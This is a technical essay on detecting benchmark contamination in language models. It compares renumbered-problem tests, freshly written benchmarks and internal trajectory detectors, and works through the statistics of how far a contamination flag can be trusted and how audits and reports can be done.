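On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math lost 6 percentage points when only the wording changed and another 12 when the numbers changed too. About two thirds of its advantage on the original problems therefore remained after rewording, and a test that depends on exact text would not have detected that part.

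Neither model did significantly better on the original GSM1k problems than on their renumbered versions. Since the same procedure produced all the reference problems, this suggests that renumbering doesn't in itself make school arithmetic harder. The GSM1k rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests the test used 200 problems, not the 500 the paper lists. With only 200 problems, it could miss a gap of a few points. The comparison also provides no control for MATH, where new numbers are more likely to change the difficulty.

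A fine-tuning experiment provides a control with harder problems. Lan and colleagues divided Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, into two halves of 2,172. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six reworded versions of each problem in one half, together with solutions, and then tested it on the original wording. On the trained half, it answered 26.1% of the originals and 17.5% of the renumbered versions correctly without reasoning. On the held-out half, the figures were 13.8% and 12.3%. The effect of memorised answers is the difference between the two gaps:

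(26.1 − 17.5) − (13.8 − 12.3) = 7.1 percentage points

This result is more specific than the one in *DICE*, whose detector flagged the unseen half of GSM8K almost as reliably as the leaked half. A second experiment, with Qwen3-8B and questions from physics, chemistry, business and finance, gave a similar result.

The model also did better on renumbered problems based on the trained half, solving 17.5% of them compared with 12.3% of those based on the other half. With this many problems, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The trained half may have been easier from the start, or the model may have learned methods that also work with new numbers. If it learned methods, the probe is right not to count these answers as recalled.

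The gap disappears when the model can reason, and Qwen2.5-Math scored 95.8% on the original GSM8K problems and 96.2% on the renumbered versions. Lan and colleagues conclude that reasoning masks memorisation. People normally report GSM8K scores with reasoning, so the result also means that memorised answers added nothing measurable to the reported score. Recall has more room to raise scores on harder benchmarks, where reasoning often fails. On Omni-MATH, accuracy rose on the half used for training and stayed about the same on the held-out half.

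### What a confidence of 0.89 means

The Zero-CoT Probe converts the gap between original and renumbered problems into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1. A statistical test first gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model were really no better on the originals. The p-value then gives a Bayes factor, BF, which measures how strongly the data favour contamination over no contamination:

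BF = 1 / (−e p ln p), for p below 1/e (about 0.37)

confidence = BF / (BF + 1)

For p = 0.01, the natural logarithm of p is −4.61, so the denominator is 2.718 × 0.01 × 4.61 = 0.125. The Bayes factor is about 8 and the confidence is 8/9, or about 0.89.

The 89% figure is an upper bound on the probability of contamination if contamination was as likely as not before the test. The formula gives an upper bound on the Bayes factor, so the real evidence may be weaker. If an auditor had thought contamination only 10% likely, the odds would rise from 1:9 to at most about 8:9, a probability of 47%. A result at the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05 gives a confidence of only 71%, assuming even prior odds. The calculation also treats any advantage on the originals as contamination, including one that arises because the new versions are harder.

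Lan and colleagues also present the confidence score as a measure of how severe the contamination is, but it depends heavily on the number of problems. In their tests on subsets of Omni-MATH, accuracies of 28% and 18% gave a confidence of 0.58 with 50 problems and 0.79 with 100. A smaller gap, 26.0% against 17.8%, gave 0.999 with 500 problems. The gap in percentage points is a better measure of severity, because the confidence score reflects only how firmly the data support a gap.

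On the public test questions of MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math's immediate answer was correct for 34.0% of the originals and 32.4% of the renumbered versions, with a confidence of 0.52. But it gave the first token of the correct answer an average probability of 0.356 on the originals and 0.269 on the renumbered versions, with a confidence above 0.998. Memory may have raised the probability of the right answers without making many of them the model's top choice, although common answers could also have a higher probability for other reasons.

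Among closed models, GPT-4o scored 38.0% on the original MATH-500 problems and 32.9% on the renumbered ones, with a confidence of 0.98. GPT-5.1 scored 39.6% and 37.6%, with a confidence of 0.55. Lan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI filtered the newer model's training data more strictly. The 2-point gap is weak evidence for this because it is not significant and neither shows contamination nor rules it out.

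### Fresh problems of the same kind

Auditors can write new problems instead of altering existing ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), the data company Scale AI commissioned GSM1k from human writers, who worked without language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed. After further checks and a final step to match the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, 1,205 of 2,108 problems remained.

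GSM1k seems to match GSM8K closely. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, human solvers completed an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k is probably no harder. Two language models trained before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even models with a clear drop could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still answered more than half of GSM1k correctly.

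Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of a drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept GSM8K out of the training data for its largest model alone. They infer that a sufficiently capable model can solve new problems of this kind even if it has seen the old ones. If so, equal scores on old and new problems show that a model's score doesn't depend on contamination, but the model may still be contaminated. GSM1k may also end up in training data, since Scale AI promised to publish it by June 2025.

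Wu and colleagues used newly generated problems to find out why Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning rewarded them at random. They had already tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving it only the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem. The model often reproduced the rest, and it answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.4% correctly on MATH-500 and 1.0% on LiveMathBench. Nobody can reliably solve a problem without seeing the last 40% of it, so this is strong evidence that the Qwen model had memorised the questions, but weaker evidence that it had memorised the answers. In the example they print, a Qwen model completes the question and then writes a full solution, so it may recall the question and work out the answer.

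Wu and colleagues' new benchmark, RandomCalculation, consists of arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, built at random from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. With the usual chat format, accuracy fell gradually as the number of steps grew, as expected from calculation. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with 5 or 10 steps, it improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones. They conclude that random rewards helped on MATH-500 by bringing out memorised answers.

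The comparison supports this conclusion but doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Random arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, and its answers are long decimals, so Wu and colleagues had to give partial rewards for close answers. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the chat format, because before training it scored far better without that format.

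*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) removed the question from word problems and left only the facts. Some models still gave the expected answer, with the same reasoning as before, and the paper attributes this to similar examples in their training data. But a reader can often guess what a school problem will ask. If a story gives sales for April and says that May's were half as large, the question is probably about the total. Wu and colleagues checked for such guessing by giving the same models partial problems from newer benchmarks, and the models failed on these.

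### When a drop is evidence of recall

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) reports drops in recent models' accuracy when the numbers in problems are changed, but the largest drops are probably not due to recall. A language model expressed each problem as a formula, chose new numbers and edited the text, and a program then calculated the new answer. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. In the new version, she sells 30 and then a fifth as many, for a total of 36. Accuracy on the renumbered GSM8K problems fell by 12 to 26 percentage points across runs with DeepSeek-R1 70B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B. On two sets of shorter problems, most results stayed near or above 98%.

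These drops are hard to reconcile with the results of Lan and colleagues, whose much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 96.2% of renumbered GSM8K problems when allowed to reason. Faulty variants would explain the difference. For example, if a problem mentions the number of people per chair twice and the edit changes only one mention, the text no longer matches the calculated answer, and a model that reasons correctly can be marked wrong. If one variant in eight had a wrong answer key, a perfect solver would lose 12.5 points. Barker and colleagues check for such errors automatically but acknowledge that passing the checks doesn't prove a variant is valid. Longer problems give more opportunities for errors, which fits the small drops on the shorter sets. The filter used by Lan and colleagues could have the opposite bias, because two models had to approve each answer and may have rejected valid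 but difficult problems.

Part of the drop in score comes from how the problems were selected. Barker and colleagues started from problems that GPT-OSS had already solved, so its starting score was 100%. A model that solves each problem on 95% of attempts will score 95% on a second run, a drop of 5 points with no change to the text. A fair comparison would also rerun the original problems.

New numbers can also make a valid problem harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that changing the numbers tests memorisation but also changes the mathematical constraints. For example, the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has the solutions 2 and 3, while x² − 5x + 5 = 0 has no whole-number solutions. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to control for this. Twelve mathematically trained doctoral students altered 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, 164 from its training part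 and 115 from its test part. In the "simple" versions, the original method still works but the answer is different. Since the students altered both parts in the same way, any added difficulty should affect both about equally. Each table cell gives accuracy on the originals and then on the simple versions.

| Model | From the training part | From the test part |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% / 7.3% | 5.2% / 7.8% |
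| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% / 35.4% | 24.3% / 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.1% / 50.0% | 58.3% / 53.9% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% / 61.0% | 64.3% / 63.5% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% / 93.3% | 94.8% / 97.4% |

MetaMath lost 25 points on problems from the training part and none on those from the test part, so added difficulty can't explain its drop. Llama shows the same pattern more weakly. These are some of the clearest signs of recall in any perturbation study, and they come from problems that developers are free to train on. The reasoning model o1-mini lost almost nothing on either part. Three other models lost 5 to 7 points on the test part, which could reflect leaked test questions, harder numbers or chance. Chance is possible because 6 points is only seven problems.

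Huang and colleagues also made "hard" versions, in which a small edit makes the original method fail. All 18 models did worse on these, and o1-mini fell from 94.3% to 78.5%. The drop is not evidence of recall, because the students deliberately made the problems harder. However, Huang and colleagues also inspected 20 errors, and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to a memorised method or assumption that no longer applied. This is memory of how to solve a type of problem, which a model can have without having stored any answer.

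*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports an even wider gap between known and new problems, with Grok 4 (heavy) scoring 76.2% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad but 11.1% on novel proof problems. However, the olympiad has only six problems, and the novel ones aren't matched to them the way GSM1k is to GSM8K, so differences in difficulty could account for much of the gap.

A model's score can drop on altered problems because it is familiar with the benchmark's style, even if it has memorised none of the items. In the GSM1k study, models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K test text tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability and had almost no drop, although their public training data contain a few GSM8K problems.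 Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen which model version to release by its GSM8K score.

### Does the model give the old answer?

Giving the old answer to a changed problem is more specific evidence of memorisation than giving some other wrong answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, using three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They chose GSM8K problems that a model could answer without reasoning in at least one of ten attempts, and changed one number in each. In English, the models still gave the old answer to 27 to 32% of the changed problems when answering without reasoning, and to 16 to 25% when answering with it.

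These figures overstate recall. About 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged, so Liu and colleagues call the figures an upper bound. Each model also had ten attempts at every problem, so it could sometimes guess the old answer.

A model can also give the old answer because it misread the change. One problem in *MATH-Perturb* asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting next to each other, which is 1/12. The hard version also requires them to present in an order that matches their seats, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12, but a person who overlooked the new condition would do the same. An old answer is better evidence of recall when no plausible mistake leads to it.

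*GeoLaux* (2025) is a new geometry benchmark, so models have little to recall from it. Gemini 3 Pro changed the numbers in 159 of the benchmark's problems, and people checked the results. The tested models did about as well as before and almost never gave the old answers. Changing the numbers therefore doesn't always lower accuracy, at least when people verify the variants.

### Effects on the score and on a single answer

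With a good control, changing the numbers in a benchmark's problems can show how much of a model's score depends on stored answers. A trajectory detector can't show this, because it would flag an item the same way whether the model needed recall or would have got the answer right anyway. The estimate applies only to a set of problems, since a model that solves one original and fails its variant may have made a slip. Testing many variants of the same problem would help, but each needs a verified answer and must be about as hard as the original.

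A trajectory comes from the original question, so it needs no altered version. It could also reveal a stored answer where accuracy shows no sign of one, as with GSM8K when the model reasons. Braun thinks internal measurements are useful mainly as independent evidence of why an accuracy gap exists, which a second measure of accuracy can't provide.

The two methods would be most useful together. For example, He and colleagues could run LogitTrace's trained detector on the contaminated exam problems with new numbers. Most of the flags should disappear if the detector responds to recalled answers, because the models have no stored answers to the new problems, but most should remain if it responds to the style of the exams. Flags could also remain because the familiar text still triggers the old answer, but then the first digit of that answer should gain probability across the layers.

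## What does a flag justify?

LogitTrace's published error rates show how often it flags items whose labels are already known. An evaluator faces the reverse problem: the detector has flagged an item, and the evaluator wants to know how likely it is that the model saw the item in training. That depends on how common contamination is in the benchmark as well as on the detector. With s for the contaminated share, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate,

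probability that a flag is right = s d / (s d + (1 − s) f)

For Qwen2.5-7B on rephrased problems, d is 63.1% and f is 2.2%. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 such items, of which 100 are contaminated. The detector flags about 63 of the 100 and about 20 of the 900 clean ones, so 63 of 83 flags are right, or 76%. If only 10 items are contaminated, it flags about 6 of them and 22 of the 990 clean ones, and 22% of the flags are right. For Qwen3-8B on the original wording, d is 87.5% and f is 14.8%. With a contaminated share of 10%, the probability is

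0.0875 / (0.0875 + 0.1332) ≈ 0.40

| Model and text | Detection / false positives | Flags that are right if 50% are contaminated | If 10% are | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 95.6% / 5.6% | 94% | 65% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rephrased | 63.1% / 2.2% | 97% | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 87.5% / 14.8% | 86% | 40% | 6% |

A flag on a rephrased problem is stronger evidence of contamination than a flag on an original one, although the detector misses far more of the rephrased problems. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is contaminated by d/f, which is about 29 for Qwen2.5-7B on rephrased text, 17 for the same model on original text, and 6 for Qwen3-8B.

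A flag means little without a rough estimate of the share of benchmark items that are contaminated. If a benchmark appeared after the model's training ended, that share should be close to zero, so nearly every flag would be false. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, could complete more than half of MATH-500 word for word, so an evaluator would suspect contamination in any MATH-500 item even without a flag.

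The error rates are also estimates. Even if the 2.2% comes from all of the roughly 400 clean items, its 95% interval runs from about 1.2% to 4.2%. The 76% in the example could then be anywhere from 63% to 85%, before allowing for any differences between the evaluator's benchmark and the exams He's team used.

### Estimating the contaminated share of a benchmark

The flagged share of a benchmark, q, consists of correct flags and false ones:

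q = s d + (1 − s) f

Solving for s gives

s = (q − f) / (d − f)

If the detector flags 50 of 500 rephrased items for Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated share of contaminated items is (0.100 − 0.022) / (0.631 − 0.022), or 12.8%. Random variation in the number of flags adds an error of about 4 percentage points either way. The estimate implies that about 64 items are contaminated, that 10 of the 50 flags are false and that the detector missed 24 contaminated items. It doesn't show which items are contaminated, so an evaluator with good evidence about the benchmark may still be unable to defend a verdict on any one question.

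The accuracy of the estimate depends on both error rates. For Llama-3.1-8B, LogitTrace detected 95.7% of the supposedly natural contamination but only 45.1% of the problems that He's team planted by heavy fine-tuning. If it flagged 30% of a new benchmark and its false positive rate was the published 12.8%, the estimated share would be 21% with the higher detection rate and 53% with the lower one. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the true one for a leak of unknown origin.

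### The MMLU result

The same formula can be applied to the 94.9% of MMLU's mathematics questions that the detector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B flagged. With that detector's published rates of 89.4% and 5.6%, the contaminated share would be

(0.949 − 0.056) / (0.894 − 0.056) ≈ 1.07

or 107%. Even if the model had seen every question, a detector that catches 89.4% of contaminated items should flag about 89.4%. Sampling error in the detection rate might explain a few points of the excess, especially if it was measured on only a fifth of the items. But the estimate would then still be close to 100%, and it would depend on error rates from other exams holding for a very different test.

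There are good reasons to think they don't hold. MMLU is multiple choice, so its answers are normally letters, but LogitTrace tracks digits. If the prompt included the options, the model was about to write A, B, C or D, and the ten digits probably held very little of the probability. Rescaling and normalisation would still have given the classifier ordinary-looking curves for those digits. If the prompt left the options out, the digit channels would suit numerical answers but not formulas or statements. He et al. describe the test only as "zero-shot", which fits either format.

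The false positive rate on MMLU is unknown, because nobody has run the detector on comparable questions that the model had certainly not seen. If none of the questions were contaminated, the rate would equal the flagged share, 94.9%. If half were contaminated and the detector flagged them all, it would be 89.8%. The flagged share alone doesn't show whether none, half or all of the questions were contaminated.

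He and colleagues conclude that much of the model's success on MMLU mathematics may come from recall, because its accuracy is 33 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. If recall caused the whole lead, it would add about 31 points to the model's overall score (33 × 0.949, the share of questions flagged). But an invented example shows that the same figures could arise without contamination. Suppose the model has seen none of 1,000 questions, and gets 90% of the 800 easy ones and 30% of the 200 hard ones right. A detector that responds to ease flags 786 of the easy questions and 163 of the hard ones, or 94.9% of the total. The model's accuracy is then 79.7% on the flagged questions and 46.5% on the rest, a lead of 33 points.

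Braun proposes checking for this by comparing accuracy again on flagged and unflagged questions that are equally difficult for a panel of models that can't have seen them. In the invented example, the lead would disappear. The check would be imprecise on MMLU, where only 5.1% of questions are unflagged.

Braun also argues that MMLU should be audited subject by subject, because its questions come from many sources and may have leaked to different degrees. Each subject would need its own new set of matched questions, and no such sets exist.

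### Contaminated does not mean recalled, and clean does not mean inferred

Even a correct flag shows only that the item was in the training data. A claim that the model recalled the answer needs separate evidence, because the model may have stored too little to help or may have worked out the answer anyway. Most answers to flagged problems survived when Yan's team weakened the neurons linked to retrieval, though the model may have retrieved some of them by other routes. Flags can also be wrong. In an appendix, He and colleagues describe LogitTrace's predictions as "diagnostic evidence rather than proof" that an item was in the training data.

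The absence of a flag is also limited evidence. With the rates for Qwen2.5-7B on rephrased text, 4% of unflagged items would be contaminated if the overall share were 10%, and 27% if it were half. And even an item that was never in the training data can be answered without inference, by guessing or from related material. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which information about an answer can reach a model:

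- The item itself leaks, in its original wording or another form.
- The training data contain the source from which someone wrote the item, such as a published case report behind a medical question.
- The item asks for a prediction, but the outcome was known before training ended. A model asked to predict which gene causes a disease may have read about its discovery.
- The item is new but follows a pattern that is very common in the training data.
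- The model finds the answer during the test, for example on the web or in a file left in the test environment.

Keeping the test set private prevents only the direct leak. The model could still recall a medical answer from the case report behind the question, even though the benchmark would count as clean in the usual sense. Familiarity with a pattern is harder to classify, because the model may be applying a learned method, which counts as inference, or only repeating the usual answer for that kind of question. A trajectory detector that takes its reading before the model starts to search can't catch an answer found during the test.

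### Combining an internal signal with altered problems

A trajectory detector and a perturbation test have different weaknesses, so using both narrows the possible explanations. Braun sets out four outcomes for comparing an internal signal with a drop in accuracy. Here, an internal signal means that the detector flags significantly more of the benchmark than of a matched unseen set. A drop means that altering the problems lowers accuracy more than it does in a control the model has not seen, as in the fine-tuning experiment for the Zero-CoT Probe.

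| | Accuracy drops on altered problems | No drop |
|---|---|---|
| Internal signal | The model probably saw the items, and recall probably raises its score | The model probably saw the items, but there is no measurable effect on its score |
| No internal signal | Something other than recall of the items may explain the drop, or the detector missed the exposure | There is no evidence of contamination at the sensitivity of these tests |

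If both are present, the evaluator can say that the score is probably inflated and estimate the inflation as the drop minus the control's drop. The share of items the detector flags can't replace this estimate, because it includes items the model would have got right anyway.

A sign of memorisation in a model's layers doesn't justify marking down its score if the score doesn't drop when the problems are changed. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on leaked GSM8K problems held up with new numbers when the model could reason. The sign could also reflect competence if the evaluator hasn't controlled for it.

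A drop in accuracy on the altered problems without a signal from the detector is the hardest outcome to interpret. Braun suggests that the model may have adapted to the benchmark's format through heavy training on similar problems. Removing the leaked items from the training data would not fix that. But this explanation is credible only if the detector could have picked up the likely amount of exposure. The altered problems may also be harder, if the control doesn't match them well.

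If neither test finds anything, the model may still have seen the items too rarely to leave a trace, or it may be capable enough to answer them without relying on memory.

### Auditing a model with open weights

The controls should come before the detector, since they determine whether its result can mean anything. A workable order is as follows.

1. Write down the benchmark, the prompt, the detector's cutoff and the planned comparison before looking at any results. An evaluator who tests many subjects or models also needs to correct for the number of tests, because at a 5% significance level about one in twenty will look positive by chance.
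2. Find an exchangeable reference set and try to separate it from the benchmark with a text-only classifier. If the classifier succeeds, as it did on WikiMIA, the audit can't support a verdict.
3. Run the whole procedure where it should find nothing. Braun recommends two such checks: assigning the labels at random, and splitting the unseen reference set into halves and treating one half as the suspected benchmark. A positive result in either points to a fault in the procedure if it keeps recurring.
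4. Measure the false positive rate on unseen items in the benchmark's own format, and use that rate to estimate the contaminated share. Report the estimate with an interval and make no claims about single items.
5. State the detection floor, which is the least contamination that the audit could reliably have found.
6. Run a second test that fails for different reasons, such as a perturbation test.

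The detection floor has two parts. One is the contaminated share. For an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false alarm rate, the smallest detectable share in a benchmark of n items is roughly

2.49 √(f (1 − f) / n) / (d − f)

With 500 items, the minimum detectable contamination rate is about 3% for Qwen2.5-7B on rephrased text and 5% for Qwen3-8B on original text. These figures assume that the error rates are exact. If the true false positive rate for Qwen2.5-7B were 4.2% instead of 2.2%, an uncontaminated benchmark would appear 3% contaminated, which equals the minimum detectable rate for that model.

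The other part is the number of copies in the training data. Braun proposes training small models on known numbers of copies, m, and fitting a curve to the strength of the signal:

signal = γ (1 − e^(−βm))

Here γ is the level at which the signal stops growing, and β controls how quickly it gets there. The floor is the smallest m that the test detects 80% of the time. Braun would consider a detector based on internal states usable if it needed no more than four copies. The least reliable step is extrapolating from small models to the one under audit, because larger models memorise more. LogitTrace has no such curve, so a negative result from it can't rule out light exposure.

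Agreement between tests adds evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. If 10% of items are contaminated, a flag with a d/f ratio of 29 raises the probability that an item is contaminated to 76%. A flag from an independent second test with a ratio of 5 would raise it to 94%, but if the second test always flags the same items as the first, the probability stays at 76%. Clean items can be used to check for independence. Two independent tests that each flag 5% of clean items should both flag the same item only 0.25% of the time. A much higher rate means that something they share, such as a tendency to flag easy questions, is causing part of the agreement. Completion and perplexity tests are a poor pair because both depend on an item's exact wording.

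### Reporting the result

Official guidance gives little help with interpreting a flag. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the shared advice of nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to consider the risk of contamination when choosing a benchmark, to keep questions or answers private where possible, to calculate how many items they need, and to report uncertainty. Interpreting results is outside its scope.

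*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends withholding part of every benchmark and comparing a model's score on that part with its score on the published part. This gives the evaluator a control and at least one uncontaminated measurement. ISED leaves open how much to withhold, but thinks it must be a lot because developers can use published items to generate similar training data. Withholding more items also makes the comparison more precise. If a model scores 83% on 100 published items and 75% on 100 withheld ones, the gap is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. With 500 items in each part, the margin falls to about 5 points.

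Evaluators also have to protect the withheld items while using them. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) warns that a company may store test questions sent to a model on its servers and train later models on them. If the model's weights are open, evaluators can avoid this by running it on their own machines.

Angulo and colleagues offer a form to publish with each score, on which the evaluator marks each of the five routes "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". An "unknown" should come with a reason: nobody outside the developer could check, nobody did check, or the information is confidential. The form records precautions, not detector results, so a low flagged share from LogitTrace would not justify entering "controlled" for direct leaks. The correct entry would usually be "unknown", with the estimated share and the detection floor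 in the note.

Few evaluators provide this much. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Of the 38 documents included, 5% fully described the handling of direct leaks, 21% at least mentioned the issue, and none covered all five routes. The coders often disagreed, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they agreed on most cases where a document gave no information.

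Some researchers go further and adjust the score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, which have had only the first, general phase of training, can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Across 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for the leaked items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

Giving no credit for leaked items treats every correct answer to them as recall, so it sets a lower limit on the model's ability. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 leaked items and 240 of 400 clean ones correctly. Its ordinary score is 67%, and its score with no credit for leaked items is 48%. Leaving the leaked items out altogether gives 60%, which is a better estimate if the leaked items are about as hard as the clean ones. Reporting all three scores shows how much the result depends on how leaked items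 are treated.

These adjustments are easier to defend for items a model can recite than for items a trajectory detector has flagged. At the published false positive rate for Qwen3-8B, withholding credit for every flagged item could lower an uncontaminated model's score by up to 14.8 points.
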